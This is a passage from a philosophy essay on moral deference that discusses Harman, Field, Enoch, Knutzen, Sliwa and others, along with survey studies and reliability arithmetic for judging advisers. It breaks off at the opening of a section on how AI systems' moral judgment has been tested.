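Field groups Weatherson with Elizabeth Harman, who also denies that moral uncertainty affects what people ought to do or whether they are to blame. But Harman's *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far* (2019) is quite favorable to moral deference. In one example, Kevin, a university teacher, is wondering whether to fail a student who has had trouble at home and has not finished the main paper for the course. He emails Lois, a senior colleague, who replies in a hurry that it would be wrong to fail him. Harman thinks Kevin can come to know this from her reply alone. She adds that people who know they are poor at hard moral questions may act more responsibly by deferring to someone better.

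Harman also argues that false moral beliefs do not excuse wrongdoing in the way that false factual beliefs do. Anne spoons poison into Bill's coffee, thinking it is sugar and having no reason to suspect otherwise, so she is not to blame. By contrast, Dawn believes that lying is never permissible. Her friend Ethan is hiding upstairs from Fred, who wants to beat him up. When Fred asks whether Ethan is there, Dawn says yes, and Fred beats him up. Dawn has thought seriously about morality and wants to do right, but Harman thinks Ethan is entitled to resent her because she knew what she was doing and cared too little about keeping him safe.

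These two views are hard to combine. If Lois's word can justify Kevin in believing something true, it seems a mistaken colleague's word could justify him in believing something false. But surely nobody is to blame for acting on a justified belief, so false moral beliefs would sometimes excuse wrongdoing after all. Harman's solution, which she calls speculative, is that false moral testimony never justifies a mature person in believing it. On her view, ordinary life gives everyone a great deal of evidence about morality, and this evidence always outweighs false testimony, even if the person fails to see what it supports. For example, a gangster told that only loyalty matters knows from his own pain that pain is bad.

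In the newspaper example, the retired editor is wrong in seven of your 34 disagreements. Harman has to say that you would not be justified in believing her in those seven cases but could be in the other 27, even though her track record is the same in all 34 and you can't tell which cases are which. The evidence of ordinary life may differ between the two groups, but it would have to be evidence that a judge who is right nine times out of ten has overlooked.

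Harman and Enoch agree that Kevin should listen to Lois, but they disagree about what he does wrong if he ignores her. Suppose he fails the student without knowing or caring whether Lois might be right. If she was right, Harman can blame him for caring too little about the student's troubles. If this is one of the rare cases in which Lois was mistaken, the student deserved to fail, and Harman has no wrong act to blame him for. Enoch can say that Kevin took a bad risk either way, like a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. Harman's view also implies that if someone does something terrible because an adviser told him to, her advice does not excuse him.

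### Field's reply

Field argues that moral and factual recklessness are alike, and that cases like Martha's only seem to show otherwise. How reckless a choice is depends on how unsure the person is, how much is at stake, and how good her evidence is. Martha is about 90 per cent sure, which is as sure as anyone can reasonably be about a philosophical question. She has read the literature, and only one dinner is at stake. Her choice may seem innocent because it is only very slightly reckless.

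Field changes these features one at a time. In one version, Martha is deciding whether to eat meat and dairy products for the rest of her life, and it becomes much less clear that she can ignore her doubts. Louise has read the same literature as Martha but is still unsure and suspects herself of wishful thinking, so her choice of steak seems more reckless than Martha's. Nora is as confident as Martha, but only because meat-eating feels natural and most people around her do it. She also seems more reckless than Martha, since as a philosophy student she could easily have looked into the question.

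We also tolerate small risks when the uncertainty is factual. Amber drives to an art gallery for pleasure, knowing there is a tiny chance she will hurt someone on the way. Most people think this is permissible. Field suggests that morality doesn't always require us to give up a pleasure to reduce a risk slightly. Alternatively, Martha and Amber may both be doing something wrong, but too minor to blame them for. Either way, they are in the same position.

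If Field is right, Enoch's cases are much better examples of recklessness than Martha's. A narrator who votes for the war despite Alon's advice has good reason to think his own view is probably mistaken, and many lives depend on such decisions. He is more like a doctor who prescribes drug A because she has a feeling about it than like Martha.

Field considers the worry that moral caution would make people cowardly. Most of Rosa Parks's contemporaries in positions of moral authority presumably thought she was wrong to defy segregation. If their disagreement should have made her unsure, a rule of caution might have kept her from acting. Field answers that disagreement should make us less confident only when it comes from people who are at least as well placed to judge, and the authorities of a biased community are not. Parks had good evidence for her view, whereas Martin, who has come to believe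 from internet forums that foreigners should be murdered, defies his community's opinion on terrible evidence.

This answer means that Field supports Enoch only in part. She thinks that ignoring moral risk is reckless, but Nora and Martin are reckless partly because they have taken their moral opinions from other people. Following an adviser reduces the risk only if there is good reason to trust her, and deferring to whoever is nearest may be as careless as deferring to nobody.

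### Whether other things are ever equal

Amber's trip to the gallery shows why the first premise needs the qualification "other things being equal", since a duty to minimise the risk of wrongdoing regardless of other considerations would keep everyone at home. But a pessimist can use the qualification too. If deferring always does some harm to a person's understanding, character or independence of mind, other things are never quite equal, and the premise never applies.

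In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen agrees with Enoch that refusing to defer "can amount to unjustified recklessness", but thinks Enoch goes too far in finding no powerful reasons against deferring. Like other moderate pessimists, Knutzen thinks these reasons remain even when they are outweighed. Just as we may still owe an apology to someone we justifiably harm, it makes sense to be a little uneasy when we justifiably defer.

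If Knutzen is right, Enoch needs a stronger premise: that reducing the risk of wrongdoing sometimes outweighs whatever is bad about deferring. The newspaper example shows roughly how bad deferring would have to be to outweigh the reduction in risk. Suppose that wrongly printing and wrongly holding back are equally grave. If you follow your own opinion when you and your adviser disagree, you have a 79 per cent chance of doing wrong. If you follow hers, the chance is 21 per cent, but you must add whatever is bad about deferring. So, in expectation, deferring is better unless it is more than about 59 per cent as bad as the wrong you are trying to avoid.

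In a small matter, such as whether you owe an old acquaintance a birthday card, working out the answer for yourself could be worth the greater chance of getting it wrong. But it is hard to believe that deferring once is more than half as bad as helping to fund an unjust war or unjustly putting a family out of their home. Many pessimists, including Fileva and Howell, would agree that the reasons to get such decisions right can outweigh the reasons against deferring.

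Who stands to lose matters as well as how much. The loss of understanding or of a chance to exercise virtue falls mainly on the person who defers, but if she refuses to defer, the wrong she risks often falls on someone else. She may accept a greater risk to herself in order to become a better judge, but it is much less clear that she may impose one on a tenant or a student for that purpose. Similarly, a trainee surgeon may not turn down help in a difficult operation because he would learn more without it.

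Refusing advice is also a rather unreliable way to gain understanding. Knutzen points out that people can understand why a moral claim is true only if it is true, and that some questions are much harder to understand than others. If the case against deferring depended on the chance of gaining understanding, it would be weak for hard questions like the ethics of torture, and weaker for people with less education. In the newspaper example, you are right in only seven of the 34 disagreements. In the other 27, following your own opinion can't lead you to understand why it is true, because it is false. You could still learn from your mistake later, but you would already have printed the letters.

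Knutzen prefers reasons that don't depend on one person's chance of success. One is close to Fileva's explanation that communities need independent thinkers to correct their moral errors, because a mistake can spread quickly when people repeat each other's conclusions. Deference can therefore harm third parties too, and the harm may be large. If nine people are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time, as often as the retired editor. With twenty-five such people, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If all of them adopted the retired editor's opinion, their majority would be right only 90 per cent of the time, and nobody would be left to notice her mistakes.

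But this problem arises when people give up their own opinions or stop voicing them. Twenty-five people could each act on the retired editor's advice when they have to decide something alone, and still give their own views when they meet to discuss. Knutzen himself says that someone who hasn't yet seen the reasons can suspend belief and think further, unless the question is urgent. The narrator could go on thinking about the war in this way and still vote with Alon today.

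### Why deference still seems fishy

Enoch agrees that there is something fishy about moral deference, and wants to explain why without giving up his argument. His explanation, like Fletcher's, is about emotions. Suppose a friend you trust tells you that your company treats its cleaners unjustly, but doesn't say how. You may be upset that there is an injustice, but someone who has seen a cleaner lose a day's wages for being ten minutes late can be angry about that. Philosophers would say that she is angry about the wrong *de re*, meaning the particular thing that makes it wrong, while you are upset about it *de dicto*, meaning the fact that something wrong is going on.

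According to Fileva, Enoch thinks that we expect a moral judgment to be an emotional achievement as well as an intellectual one, and that we expect the emotion to be about the particular wrong. Someone who defers can't yet have that emotion. A person who takes a train time on trust misses nothing comparable, because nobody expects her to have an emotional response to it.

*Moral Deference* claims two further advantages for this explanation. The first is that it covers not just other people's testimony but all opaque evidence, meaning evidence that an act is wrong which doesn't reveal what is wrong with it. Howell's amnesiac, for example, learns what he used to think about abortion. He has no other person to defer to, but his old opinion is still opaque evidence, and it gives him nothing in particular to feel anything about. The second is that the explanation extends to other evaluative subjects,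 presumably including art, since someone who calls a film moving because a friend said so hasn't been moved by it.

Fileva makes the same objection to Enoch as to Fletcher, that a moral judgment can be proper without the matching emotion. Peter Singer's arguments about poverty persuade some readers whose feelings don't follow. Other readers feel that he must be wrong but can't find the flaw. We may think one group or the other is mistaken, but we don't think either formed its judgment improperly. Fileva concludes that what bothers us is reliance on someone else's understanding or feelings, not the lack of one's own. Enoch could reply that the unmoved reader has at least found something to be moved by, such as a child who will die without a cheap medicine. If she remains unmoved for years, we may become uneasy about her too.

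If Enoch's explanation is even partly right, it fits his argument, because a missing emotion is rarely a reason to take a greater risk of wronging someone. The narrator can vote against the war today and feel horror at it later, after reading about the villages it would have destroyed.

It also brings Enoch close to Weatherson. A person who defers in order to lower her risk of doing wrong is moved by the thought that her act might be wrong, whatever would make it wrong. That is a concern *de dicto*, and both philosophers find something lacking in it. Weatherson infers that she has no duty to be cautious, while Enoch infers only that her caution is a second-best way to respond to a wrong. Enoch's conclusion seems better when someone else will bear the consequences. A tenant facing an unjust eviction would no doubt like a landlord who cared about her and her children, but she would still prefer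 one who held back only because he worried about doing wrong to one who evicted her because he couldn't see the problem.

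## Cases where deference in belief and deference in action seem to differ

If the main reason to defer is to avoid wronging people, acting on a better judge's verdict should be easier to defend than believing it. Belief does often look more questionable than action, but sometimes acting on the verdict without believing it looks worse than doing both.

### The shirt

Howell can wear the shirt his wife picks, but it would be odd for him to assert that it looks good if he can't see that it does. This is clearly a gap between acting and asserting, but less clearly one between acting and believing, since "She has a good eye, so this one probably looks better" is an ordinary thought. Wearing the shirt is harmless because the point is to look presentable, and he will look just as presentable whether or not he can tell.

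It isn't obvious why deference in action should be wrong in moral matters, as Howell suggests. The point of returning a lost wallet is that the owner gets it back, and she does whether or not returning it was the finder's own idea.

His suggestion is difficult to test, partly because the shirt example differs from most moral examples in several ways at once. Wodak (2021), in *Approving on the Basis of Moral and Aesthetic Testimony*, warns against relying on comparisons like this. To find out whether burnt toast causes cancer, we should compare people who are alike except in whether they eat it, rather than people who eat it with people who smoke. The shirt example differs from the question of whether to push a man in front of a trolley in how much is at stake and who will suffer from a mistake, as well as in whether the question is moral.

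Suppose a man is about to leave for a party in a T-shirt with a joke about divorce on it. In one version, his wife tells him that it looks awful. In the other, she tells him that it would be unkind to wear it, although he knows as well as she does who will be there. In both versions, he can't see what she means but changes anyway. Both responses seem fine, and if anything he has more reason to change in the moral version.

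The two versions differ in what happens after he defers. Nobody will mind if he never thinks again about why the T-shirt looked awful, but we may think a little less of him if he never wonders what was unkind about the joke. Howell's suggestion may therefore reflect what we expect people to do after they have deferred, rather than a fault in deferring.

Aesthetic deference in action isn't always harmless either. A man on the jury of a painting prize might vote every year for whatever the woman next to him prefers. Even if her taste is better than his, the organisers wanted his judgment as well as hers. A pessimist could say that everyone is in the juror's position on moral matters, which is close to Fileva's view that we expect nearly every adult to help work out what is right. That would explain why moral deference in action often seems worse than letting someone else choose a shirt, but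 it wouldn't give the man with the T-shirt a reason to keep it on.

### A cousin who needs somewhere to sleep

In *A Plea for Moral Deference*, Sreenivasan (2015) imagines that his poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview and has asked to stay with him. Sreenivasan has a small apartment, a baby and no spare couch. He could put his cousin on the floor, pay for a modest hotel, or ask a friend with a larger place to host him. The hotel would strain his budget, and his cousin might be offended at being sent to stay with a stranger. Sreenivasan is glad to help, but he has no idea whether generosity requires him to pay for the hotel.

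The host asks Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity. She says that paying would be excessive, and that he should offer both the friend's couch and his own floor and let his cousin choose. He can't see why she is right, but he takes her word for it.

Sreenivasan finds nothing objectionable in this. He agrees that it would be better if the host understood the matter himself, if only because Gina won't always be around to ask. But suppose the host can't understand it. Then he can defer, guess or do nothing, and none of these will give him any understanding. Sreenivasan thinks the value of understanding therefore gives the host no reason at all, not even an outweighed one, because it doesn't favour any of these options.

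This is convincing about action. The cousin has to sleep somewhere, and doing nothing would be bad for him without helping the host understand anything. But the host has an option Sreenivasan doesn't list: he could do what Gina suggests and stay undecided about whether generosity requires the hotel. His cousin would sleep just as well. Sreenivasan could reply that staying undecided is pointless if the host will never understand. But few people can be sure they never will, and the host is more likely to go on thinking about a question he hasn't settled.

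Suppose that the host could work out the answer himself, and that doing so would be best. Sreenivasan accepts that deferring would then be unjustified. He rightly points out that guessing would be unjustified for the same reason, so the objection is not to deference as such. But pessimists don't need an objection that applies only to deference, because the contrast they draw is between moral and factual testimony. If the host may take Gina's word for the price of a hotel room but ought to think for himself about generosity when he can, that contrast holds, even though guessing would be just as bad.

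Gina also leaves part of the decision to him, even if he believes everything she says. She has told him what generosity requires, but he still has to judge whether anything else matters, such as how his wife will cope with a guest on the floor and a baby who wakes at every noise.

### Peter and the women who know better

In Karen Jones's example, the women in Peter's group tell him that a would-be member is sexist, and he should believe them. This is one of the most persuasive cases for deference in belief, and even Knutzen, a moderate pessimist, agrees that Peter should defer.

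Sliwa explains how the women could be better judges than Peter without having any moral principle that he lacks. Recognising unfairness or sexism is partly a skill, like reading an X-ray. Someone who has seen hundreds of X-rays can tell a sign of disease from a harmless blotch, and people from different backgrounds have had different amounts of practice at recognising particular wrongs. Sliwa adds that background doesn't guarantee good judgement, since a woman could also see sexism where there is none. Peter already believes that sexism is wrong and relies on the women only to recognise it.

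Whether he believes the women makes no difference to the vote. But if he tells them, "I'll vote with you, but I'm not convinced he's sexist," one of them could fairly complain that he is humouring her, even though they get the result they wanted. So acting without believing seems worse here than doing both. This is probably because the women are telling him how a man treats people like them, so when he withholds belief he is responding to them as well as to their claim. Gina, by contrast, would hardly be hurt to learn that the host is still unsure about generosity.

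Sliwa suggests that trusting such judgments might also help a man to recognise sexism for himself. Peter will probably learn more if he believes the women than if he only votes as they advise, because accepting that a particular remark was sexist gives him an example to compare with later remarks.

The man who wants to join has interests too. If the women are mistaken, he loses his place, and Peter will also think badly of him because of something Peter hasn't noticed himself. That gives Peter a good reason not to repeat the accusation to others, but a weaker reason not to believe it, since the example assumes that the women are much better judges than Peter is.

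### People who ask for advice

Sliwa's other cases are more ordinary. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding. Sara's parents, who are less wealthy than Tom's, have offered a sum that will cover less than half the cost. The couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents for more. We can suppose they know that his parents would be happy to pay, so they aren't asking how his parents would feel. Because a yes would save them money, they don't trust their own judgment and ask a friend. In another case, Anna, a journalist, is leaving for a dangerous region. Her family will be terribly worried if she tells them where she is going, but she isn't sure whether evading their questions would amount to lying, so she also asks a friend.

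Sliwa sees nothing wrong with relying on a friend in these cases, and concludes that there is no general problem with forming moral beliefs on testimony. But Tom, Sara and Anna also have to decide what to do, and it may be the way they decide that we approve of. Pessimists can press this point by asking what exactly Tom and Sara do with their friend's answer. There are three main possibilities:

- They treat it as one more piece of evidence and make up their own minds, in which case they haven't purely deferred.
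- They do what the friend recommends without forming an opinion about whether it is fair, in which case they have deferred only in action.
- They come to believe that it is fair solely because the friend says so. This is deference in belief, but the case may now look less innocent. If Tom's father asks why they thought it fair, they will have to say that they have no idea but that their friend was sure.

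On this view, no way of filling in the story gives Sliwa an innocent case of pure deference in belief.

The second possibility helps only those pessimists who don't object to deference in action. A pessimist who thinks, like Nickel, that people should grasp the reasons for what they do must find some fault with Tom and Sara even if they form no belief. But there seems to be little wrong with asking a sensible friend and doing what she says, and most people would probably think better of Tom and Sara for it than for trusting their own judgment.

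The third possibility isn't always troubling, either. Sliwa describes a woman who wants to be polite but can't always tell whether an email sounds rude. When she is unsure, she asks a friend who is a better judge of tone, and believes the friend even if the email had seemed fine to her. There is little wrong with this belief, though a pessimist can say that rudeness is a matter of manners, not morality.

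Tom and Sara may also be better placed than the third possibility suggests. Knutzen borrows a distinction from Eric Wiland between deferring about which reasons bear on a question and deferring about how to weigh them. Tom and Sara know that his parents are richer and that hers have already offered what they can, and they may need their friend only to tell them whether this is enough to make the request fair. They can then give Tom's father these facts as reasons. Knutzen would object that these reasons aren't what convinced them, but they still bear on whether the request is fair, and Tom's father can dispute them.

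Other requests for advice are disturbing. In one of Sliwa's examples, Sam sees a child drowning in a lake. He can't decide whether to save the child, because he would ruin his expensive new suit, so he calls a friend, who tells him to do it. Sliwa says that Sam's ignorance is what disturbs us, and that someone so ignorant should certainly rely on other people. Sam must go into the water whatever he believes, but he would be even more alarming if he deferred only in action and went in still undecided about whether the child mattered more than the suit.

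Sliwa defends deference in belief but finds fault with some deference in action. In one of her examples, Susan asks her mother about every hard moral decision so that she can blame her mother if things go wrong. In another, Maria lets her husband make all her moral decisions because she has no self-confidence. Sliwa says that neither woman is taking moral testimony, because each is using someone else to decide for her. Someone who takes testimony relies on another person for a belief and then decides for herself.

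Susan's fault is that she wants someone to blame. Maria's case is troubling because she has handed over all her moral decisions to her husband, apparently for good, and Sliwa says it would be equally troubling if she deferred to him about what to wear and what to eat. The trouble in these cases isn't a lack of belief, since nobody objects when Howell lets his wife decide about shirts, and Maria would be no better off if she also believed everything her husband told her. The cases therefore don't show that it is fine to believe moral claims on trust but wrong to act on them.

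### One urgent choice and twenty years of doing as one is told

Knutzen thinks there is a standing presumption against moral deference, though other considerations can override it. How long the deference lasts is central to his view. He is most troubled by chronic deference, in which a person relies on someone else's moral judgment indefinitely and never tries to see the reasons herself.

Suppose you tell someone that it would be wrong to hunt arctic foxes to extinction, and he believes you. Knutzen finds this slightly troubling. It would be more disappointing if he still believed it twenty years later purely because you said so, even though his evidence would be no worse. But nobody would mind if he still relied on you to know how far the foxes range. Similarly, a student who can't follow his professor's argument for a moral conclusion might accept the conclusion on the professor's authority.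 Little has gone wrong if he thinks about it later and the argument begins to make sense, but Knutzen thinks something has clearly gone wrong if he still has only the professor's word years afterwards.

He allows exceptions for people who lack the capacity for this kind of reflection and for people who have more important things to do. Someone whose judgment is getting worse with age might also do better to keep an old belief than to rethink it.

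Testimony may not be to blame for what goes wrong over the twenty years. A woman who thought hard about capital punishment at university might now remember her conclusion but none of the arguments. She can't say why she holds her belief either, though she took nobody's word for it. If she seems almost as disappointing as the student, the problem is mainly that people leave their moral beliefs unexamined. Knutzen could probably accept this, because he says it hardly matters how a belief first arose. If he woke in the night convinced that eating meat was wrong, and later found good reasons to think so, nobody would care where the idea came from.

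Two of his reasons for objecting to chronic deference apply to conduct as well as belief. One is that people should know why they follow the rules they live by. He imagines a society that ostracises anyone who fails to hop on one foot while waiting at a bus stop. Its members know the rule but can't know why they should follow it, because there is no reason. Moral rules do have reasons, and a person who never looks for them is in some ways like the people at the bus stop. His other reason is that we use what we already understand, like a map, to work out what to do in new cases. If we copy part of the map from someone else, it won't help us much beyond that part.

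A belief or a policy can last twenty years, but a single act can't. Suppose a landlord's business partner, who is a better judge of such things, tells him it would be wrong to raise a poor tenant's rent. The landlord can't see why, but the rent letter has to go out today, and the tenant may lose her home if he raises the rent. He leaves it alone. Knutzen thinks deference is clearly required when someone has to act, the stakes are substantial and another person is better placed to judge, so Knutzen should approve of the landlord's decision.

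Now suppose the landlord applies the same advice to all his poor tenants for twenty years and never asks why. His tenants have no complaint about their rent. But he won't know what to do about a tenant who has come into money, or one who sublets her flat at a profit, and if his partner dies he will have nobody to ask. A landlord who asks his partner about every repair, deposit and eviction, and always does what he is told, might be worse, because he hardly ever makes a moral decision of his own. Covaci's (2019) worry about losing the capacity to deliberate applies much more to him than to the first landlord, who has repeated one borrowed decision many times.

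So Knutzen's contrast carries over to action, but the remedy is different. A person who has held a belief for twenty years on someone else's word can suspend it while she thinks. If the first landlord suspends his policy while he thinks, his tenants will pay higher rent in the meantime. He should keep leaving their rent alone and start asking why he should. The longer he has deferred, the more reason he has to think for himself, but that doesn't give him a reason to stop doing what his partner advised.

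Where less is at stake, Knutzen thinks people may take some moral risks to use their own judgment. He compares them to parents, who don't have to hand their children over to someone who would raise them better, even though the parents' own mistakes will do the children some harm. The comparison works well for everyday decisions, but a good parent calls a doctor when a child has a dangerous fever and doesn't insist on diagnosing it herself first.

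### What other people think about these cases

Philosophers' reactions to such cases may not be typical, so it is useful to know what other people think. For *Why don't we trust moral testimony?* (2019), Andow surveyed 301 people recruited through Amazon's MTurk in October 2016. He randomly assigned each person to questions about one kind of claim: that a painting is large, that an action is immoral, or that a painting is beautiful. Participants rated whether it is legitimate to form an opinion about such a claim by relying solely on a friend's word, and whether someone who does so knows that the claim is true. They answered the same questions about relying on firsthand experience. The table gives their average ratings, rounded to whole numbers, on a scale whose midpoint is zero.

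| Claim | Legitimate: friend | Legitimate: firsthand | Knowledge: friend | Knowledge: firsthand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A painting is large | −1 | 47 | 47 | 46 |
| An action is immoral | −32 | 31 | −22 | 37 |
| A painting is beautiful | −48 | 56 | −38 | 53 |

Participants thought that people can learn the size of a painting from a friend, but mostly doubted that people can learn from a friend that an action is immoral. They also rated moral opinions as less legitimate than opinions about size, but they did so even when both rested on firsthand experience. Relying on a friend did not lower the ratings for moral opinions significantly more than the ratings for opinions about size.

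Andow also asked how often people disagree about such claims or deceive others about them. Perceived disagreement accounted for about 36 per cent of the difference in legitimacy between trusting a friend about morality and trusting one about size, and perceived deception for about 35 per cent. These figures overlap, so they can't be added together. Neither factor explained the difference in knowledge.

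Andow's survey tested only belief. He asked about forming opinions and having knowledge, but not about acting on a friend's word. He also didn't say that the friend was reliable, so some of the low ratings may reflect doubts about the friend. Pessimists object to moral deference even when the adviser is known to be reliable.

Brick's *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity* (2024) comes closer to testing action. To find out whether deference bothers people because it seems inauthentic, as Mogensen suggests, Brick recruited 451 people in the United States through the website Prolific. They all read a version of Eleanor's story that ends with her becoming a vegetarian. In one version she thinks the matter through and reaches her friend's conclusion, and in the other she simply believes her friend. On a five-point scale, participants felt less positive about Eleanor when she deferred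 (2.86, against 3.60). They also agreed less that she was being true to herself (2.50, against 3.82).

Brick's second study, which had 901 participants and used seven-point scales, found the same pattern. Participants' feelings about Eleanor averaged 4.11 when she deferred and 4.81 when she thought for herself, and their ratings of her authenticity averaged 3.59 and 5.09. Other participants read that Eleanor asked her friend how to cook meat and learned that a searing pan works best. Their feelings about her averaged 4.94 whether she took this on trust or looked into it herself, though they rated her slightly less authentic when she took it on trust.

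In both studies, ratings of authenticity accounted statistically for a little over 70 per cent of the difference in feelings between the two moral versions. This doesn't show that seeming inauthentic made people think less of Eleanor, because they may have thought less of her for some other reason and rated her less authentic as a result. The moral story, unlike the cooking story, also says that Eleanor asked her friend "rather than thinking further", so some participants may have thought her lazy. Their disapproval was mild, with average feelings about the Eleanor who deferred just below neutral in the first study and just above it in the second.

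Brick's studies don't separate belief from action. The Eleanor who defers both believes her friend and changes what she eats, so we can't tell which of these bothers people. A further study could add an Eleanor who gives up meat on her friend's word while still undecided about whether eating it is wrong. If participants liked her better than the Eleanor who believed her friend, that would suggest they object mainly to believing on trust. If they liked her no better, they might want people to think for themselves both when forming a belief and when deciding what to eat.

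## How to tell who judges morality more reliably, and how AI systems perform

Voting with Alon about the war, or following the retired editor about the letters, makes sense only if they are better judges. You can check whether a weather forecaster is reliable by comparing her forecasts with the next day's weather. To check a moral adviser in the same way, it seems you would have to compare her verdicts with the truth about right and wrong. You could do that only if you already knew the truth, and then you wouldn't need her. Philosophers call this the credentials problem.

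Despite this problem, some people may still judge morality better than others. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, the vast majority of whom believe in moral expertise and think that philosophical training helps people to acquire it. They disagree about what it consists in, which makes it harder to recognise. Cholbi (2018) argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that it consists at least partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If he is right, Eleanor would have to settle which theory is best before she could be sure that her friend was an expert. But the argument that refusing to defer is reckless requires only someone who is right more often than Eleanor is, and such a person might know no moral theory.

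### Building up a record

Howell thinks the credentials problem is less serious than it looks. A person can judge some moral questions well and others badly, so she can test an adviser on the questions she judges well and defer to him on the rest. For example, Eleanor may know a lot about friendship but very little about moral questions involving animals. If her friend has shown good judgment about broken promises and family quarrels for years, Eleanor has some reason to listen to her about eating meat.

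This is probably how most people choose whom to ask, but it relies on good judgment carrying over from one subject to another. A slave owner could be scrupulous about his debts. Eleanor's friend might be wise about quarrels because she is fond of people, which wouldn't help her with pigs. So her friend's record is better evidence if the questions Eleanor can check are similar to the one she can't.

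Howell's other reply is that we can take someone's word for who is reliable. This reply relies on the comparison with scientists. In the most advanced parts of science, a handful of people assess one another's work, and the rest of us defer to them without qualms.

With science, however, someone further back in the chain has usually checked the experts' claims against the world. Even people who know no engineering or medicine can see that bridges stay up and vaccines work. It is harder to say what could check moral claims in this way. A planter in 1820 who asked his neighbours to recommend a good judge of right and wrong would probably have been sent to someone who shared their views.

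Howell doubts that we have to establish a source's reliability before we can learn from it. If we did, we would first have to establish the reliability of whatever told us about the source, and so on without end. People ask strangers for directions and believe the answer unless something seems wrong. Howell may well be right about what knowledge requires, but someone who asks for directions usually has no opinion about the way. The narrator has an opinion about the war, and to set it aside he needs reason to think that Alon is the better judge, not just that Alon is good enough to believe.

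Comparing two judges is difficult when one judge's answers are used to mark the other's. In the newspaper example, you are right 70 per cent of the time and the retired editor 90 per cent. If your mistakes are independent and you mark her right whenever she agrees with you, she will score only 66 out of 100. An adviser no better than you would score 58, and you would need a couple of hundred cases to tell the two apart with much confidence. Worse, an adviser who shared all your mistakes would score 100, despite being right only 70 per cent of the time.

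Agreement can reveal more if there are at least three judges whose mistakes are independent. It can then show how often each judge is right, even if nobody knows the correct answers. When two judges are right with probabilities *a* and *b*, they agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1). Suppose you and the retired editor agree in 66 per cent of cases, you and a colleague agree in 62 per cent, and the editor and the colleague agree in 74 per cent. Doubling and subtracting 1 gives 0.32, 0.24 and 0.48. Multiplying the two figures that involve the editor, 0.32 and 0.48, and dividing by 0.24 gives 0.64, which is (2*a* − 1)² when *a* is her probability of being right. So if she is right more often than not, she is right 90 per cent of the time. The same steps give 70 per cent for you and 80 per cent for your colleague.

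This calculation works only if the judges' mistakes are independent. Three planters in 1820 would have shared the same mistakes about slavery and agreed nearly every time, so the calculation would have rated all three as almost perfectly reliable.

### An adviser who may or may not be good

Suppose you have heard conflicting reports about the retired editor. As far as you can tell, she is equally likely to be right 90 per cent of the time or 50 per cent of the time. On average, you can expect her to be right 70 per cent of the time, the same as you. In 100 cases you can expect to disagree 42 times, and each of you will be right in 21 of them. You are equally likely to do wrong whether you follow her judgment or your own, so that likelihood gives you no reason to defer to her. You would have a reason only if the wrong she warned you about was graver than the wrong you would risk by listening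 to her.

A short record can remove much of this doubt. If you ask her five questions whose answers you are sure of, and she gets them all right, the chance that she is the good judge rises from 50 to 95 per cent, and you can expect her to be right 88 per cent of the time. But this assumes that she does equally well on questions you are unsure of. The questions you can mark most easily are often too easy to separate good judges from bad ones. Almost everyone knows that it is wrong to torture people for fun, including people who would do no better than chance at deciding whether to print the letters.

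### Equals who disagree

Moral deference may often look suspect because the adviser is no better placed than the person who defers. Davia and Palmira develop this idea in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, in reply to McGrath's puzzle about why moral deference seems odder than deferring to a geographer. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, some people ought to be better at finding them, and deferring to those people should seem no odder.

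McGrath limits the puzzle to pure deference, which for her excludes cases where the two people differ in factual knowledge, bias, tiredness or drunkenness. For example, nobody objects if a teacher who is annoyed with a disruptive student asks a colleague what grade the student's paper deserves, but this isn't pure deference, because the colleague is less biased.

Davia and Palmira argue that once we remove these differences, the two people are epistemic peers. They use Thomas Kelly's definition, on which peers on a question are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments, and equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. When a peer disagrees with you, some philosophers say you may keep your opinion, while others say you should move towards your peer's or suspend judgment. But none of them thinks you should simply adopt your peer's opinion, on moral questions or any others. So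 if a man slaps a colleague at a seminar and can say only that a friend told him it was permissible, he looks foolish because his friend was in no better position to know.

Davia and Palmira think this explains more than an appeal to understanding does. Suppose you could either make a moral decision yourself or defer to a moral philosopher whose judgment is as good as yours, and you know that a neurosurgeon will later erase your memory of any thinking you do. You will gain no lasting understanding either way, but they think deferring still looks suspicious. That seems right when her judgment is only as good as yours. If it were much better, and the decision affected other people, it would be harder to see what was wrong with deferring to her.

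Unlike many of the pessimists' objections, this one applies to action as well as belief. If two people are each right 70 per cent of the time, each will be right in half of their disagreements, so neither lowers the risk of doing wrong by following the other. But once one has good reason to think the other is the better judge, the objection no longer applies to either belief or action.

It therefore leaves several cases unexplained. Eleanor hasn't thought much about meat and her friend presumably has, so they aren't equally familiar with the arguments. Google Morals isn't a peer of its users either, but Howell still objects to relying on it. Two people might know the same facts and be equally clever and fair-minded, while one of them is better at recognising cruelty. Davia and Palmira don't deny this, and they allow that there may be moral experts to whom we can sometimes defer. They argue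 only that someone who uses McGrath's puzzle against moral facts isn't entitled to assume that such a difference exists.

Nguyen (2010), in *Autonomy, Understanding, and Moral Disagreement*, argues that a peer's disagreement is evidence about one's own reliability, even when it is no reason to switch sides. A student who has to do her own maths homework can't copy her neighbour's answer, but she can compare answers and look for a mistake if they differ. Similarly, if someone thinks eating meat is fine and finds out that a thoughtful friend thinks it is wrong, she learns that her own reasoning may be faulty. Nguyen says that this is a non-moral fact about her, like the fact that she was on drugs when she made a judgment. So even someone who insists on reaching all her moral beliefs by her own reasoning can let disagreement lower her confidence in them.

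It is easier to find someone whose disagreement should make you less confident than someone you should follow, because the first person doesn't have to be a better judge than you. You only need some reason to think that she does better than chance. If you are 70 per cent sure of something and a person who is right 60 per cent of the time disagrees, your confidence should fall to about 61 per cent. If she is right 70 per cent of the time, it should fall to 50 per cent.

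Nguyen holds that people can't acquire new moral beliefs in this way, only lose confidence in those they have. On a yes-or-no question the difference is slight, since becoming less sure that eating meat is fine means becoming more sure that it is wrong. But losing confidence can change what someone ought to do even if her opinion stays the same. As Nguyen says, most of us think that before doing something drastic and irrevocable, such as killing someone, a person must be very sure that it is right.

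### What tests of AI systems have measured

Researchers who test AI systems' moral judgment also face the credentials problem. They have no agreed list of right answers to hard moral questions, so they have mostly measured something other than whether the systems' answers are correct.

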